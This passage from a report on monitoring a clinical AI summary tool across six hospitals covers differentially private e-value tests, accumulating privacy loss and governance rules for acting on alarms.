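Kuang and colleagues recover some of the loss by lowering the alarm threshold for a single test. Because they know the exact distribution of the noise, they can do this without exceeding a 5% false-alarm chance. By their formula, the threshold in this example drops from 20 to about 7.9. In their simulations, with Δ = 1 and μ = 0.25, the private test detected about five times as many real effects with the lower threshold as with the usual one. With little noise, it even beat the non-private test, because that test still used the overcautious threshold of 20. Monitoring that continues month after month still needs the threshold of 20.

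Privacy can also delay an alarm. *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how fast any private e-value can grow. The best method restricts how much a single case can multiply the evidence. In the hospitals' example, an ε of 0.7 or more need not slow the alarm in the long run. At ε = 0.1, one failure can multiply the evidence by only about 1.1 instead of 2, and an alarm takes about 16,000 cases or more, instead of about 4,000.

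Their algorithm releases a new figure only after a batch of cases, and the batches grow longer, so it adds noise less often. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, it stopped earlier than DP-SPRT, a recent rival method, in every setting. Csillag and Mesquita tested monthly-style batches on public forest-cover data with an artificial deterioration, and their private alarms often came very close to the non-private one. Neither test involved failures as rare as the hospitals'; Jacobsen and colleagues tested a baseline rate of 30%.

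### When privacy losses add up

Suppose the coordinator publishes a noisy failure count every month for a year, each with ε = 1. A patient's total privacy loss depends on how many of the twelve counts include that patient's records.

A patient whose summary is sampled in only one month has a total ε of 1 for the year, while a dialysis patient with a summary sampled every month has a total of 12. One release could raise a journalist's suspicion of an error from 10% to at most 23%, but twelve releases about the same summary could raise it above 99.99%, leaving the patient with effectively no protection. Keeping the total at 1 would require an ε of 1/12 each month, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of 17 failures.

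Running totals cause this problem even if every patient is sampled only once. If each month the coordinator publishes the total since January with fresh noise, January's patients are in all twelve releases. The coordinator should instead publish a noisy count of each month's new cases, which readers can add up with no further loss of privacy. The noise in the yearly total then has a standard deviation of √12 × 1.4, or about 4.9 failures.

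Repeated releases of private e-values about the same data also use up privacy. Over twelve releases, Kuang and colleagues' privacy-loss parameter μ grows by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. If each e-value comes from different patients, Csillag and Mesquita show that the coordinator can release both an earlier e-value and its product with the next one without additional privacy loss. The hospitals' protocol allows each patient to contribute to one summary per quarter, so for a year of monitoring they should change the limit to one per year. Corrections count toward this limit because a second noisy release about the same patients uses up more privacy.

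### Acting on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody has to respond to it. The title of *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* refers to the lack of such a person. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* calls for monitoring with a clear owner and "stop rules". Luis and colleagues list escalation thresholds among the things their own service still has to define. The six hospitals might agree on an owner, stop rules and escalation thresholds before they start.

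| Trigger | Whom to tell | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The average running e-value reaches 5 | The safety lead at each hospital | Each hospital rereads its failures and checks for recent changes. The tool stays in use. |
| The average reaches 20 | Safety leads, medical directors and the vendor, within one working day | Each hospital reviews 200 extra summaries. Each medical director decides whether to suspend the tool locally. |
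| An error seriously harms a patient, or could easily have done so | That hospital's medical director, at once, then the other hospitals | The director may suspend the tool without waiting for any statistics. |
| The investigation finds a fault in the tool | Every hospital that uses the tool, including non-members | The vendor withdraws the version or restores the previous one. |

The warning in the first row has up to a 20% chance of ever being triggered falsely, which is acceptable for a step that takes a few hours. The coordinator does not treat the patients and cannot judge what staff would do without the tool, so it may recommend suspension but should not be able to order it. Each hospital needs a way to write summaries by hand if the tool is suspended.

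The hospitals also have to agree on when the coordinator may name one of them. After a warning, nobody outside a hospital needs to know its result. After an alarm, every hospital discloses its e-value and counts to an independent auditor, who tells the others what kind of failure to look for but not where it happened. The auditor names the hospital to the other members only if the hospital agrees, if it has not begun an investigation within two weeks, or if the other members cannot protect their patients without knowing which hospital it is. Legal duties to inform regulators and harmed patients still apply. Competing firms could use the same rules but let the auditor name a firm only to the vendor.

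The auditor first has to check whether the alarm is real, because stricter reviewers, a typing error or a false report can raise an e-value even when the tool has not got worse. The hospitals have to keep the evidence long enough for this check. Luis and colleagues could not analyse image quality or the AI's findings at one trust because their platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before they extracted that trust's data.

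*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that before a hospital switches the tool back on, it revalidate the tool if the change warrants it, have a named person approve the update, and have a plan for reversing it. The tool should be retrained only after someone has found the cause. In a school, if the essay detector triggers an alarm, the head teacher should also stop using its flags in disciplinary cases and reopen the cases that relied on them.
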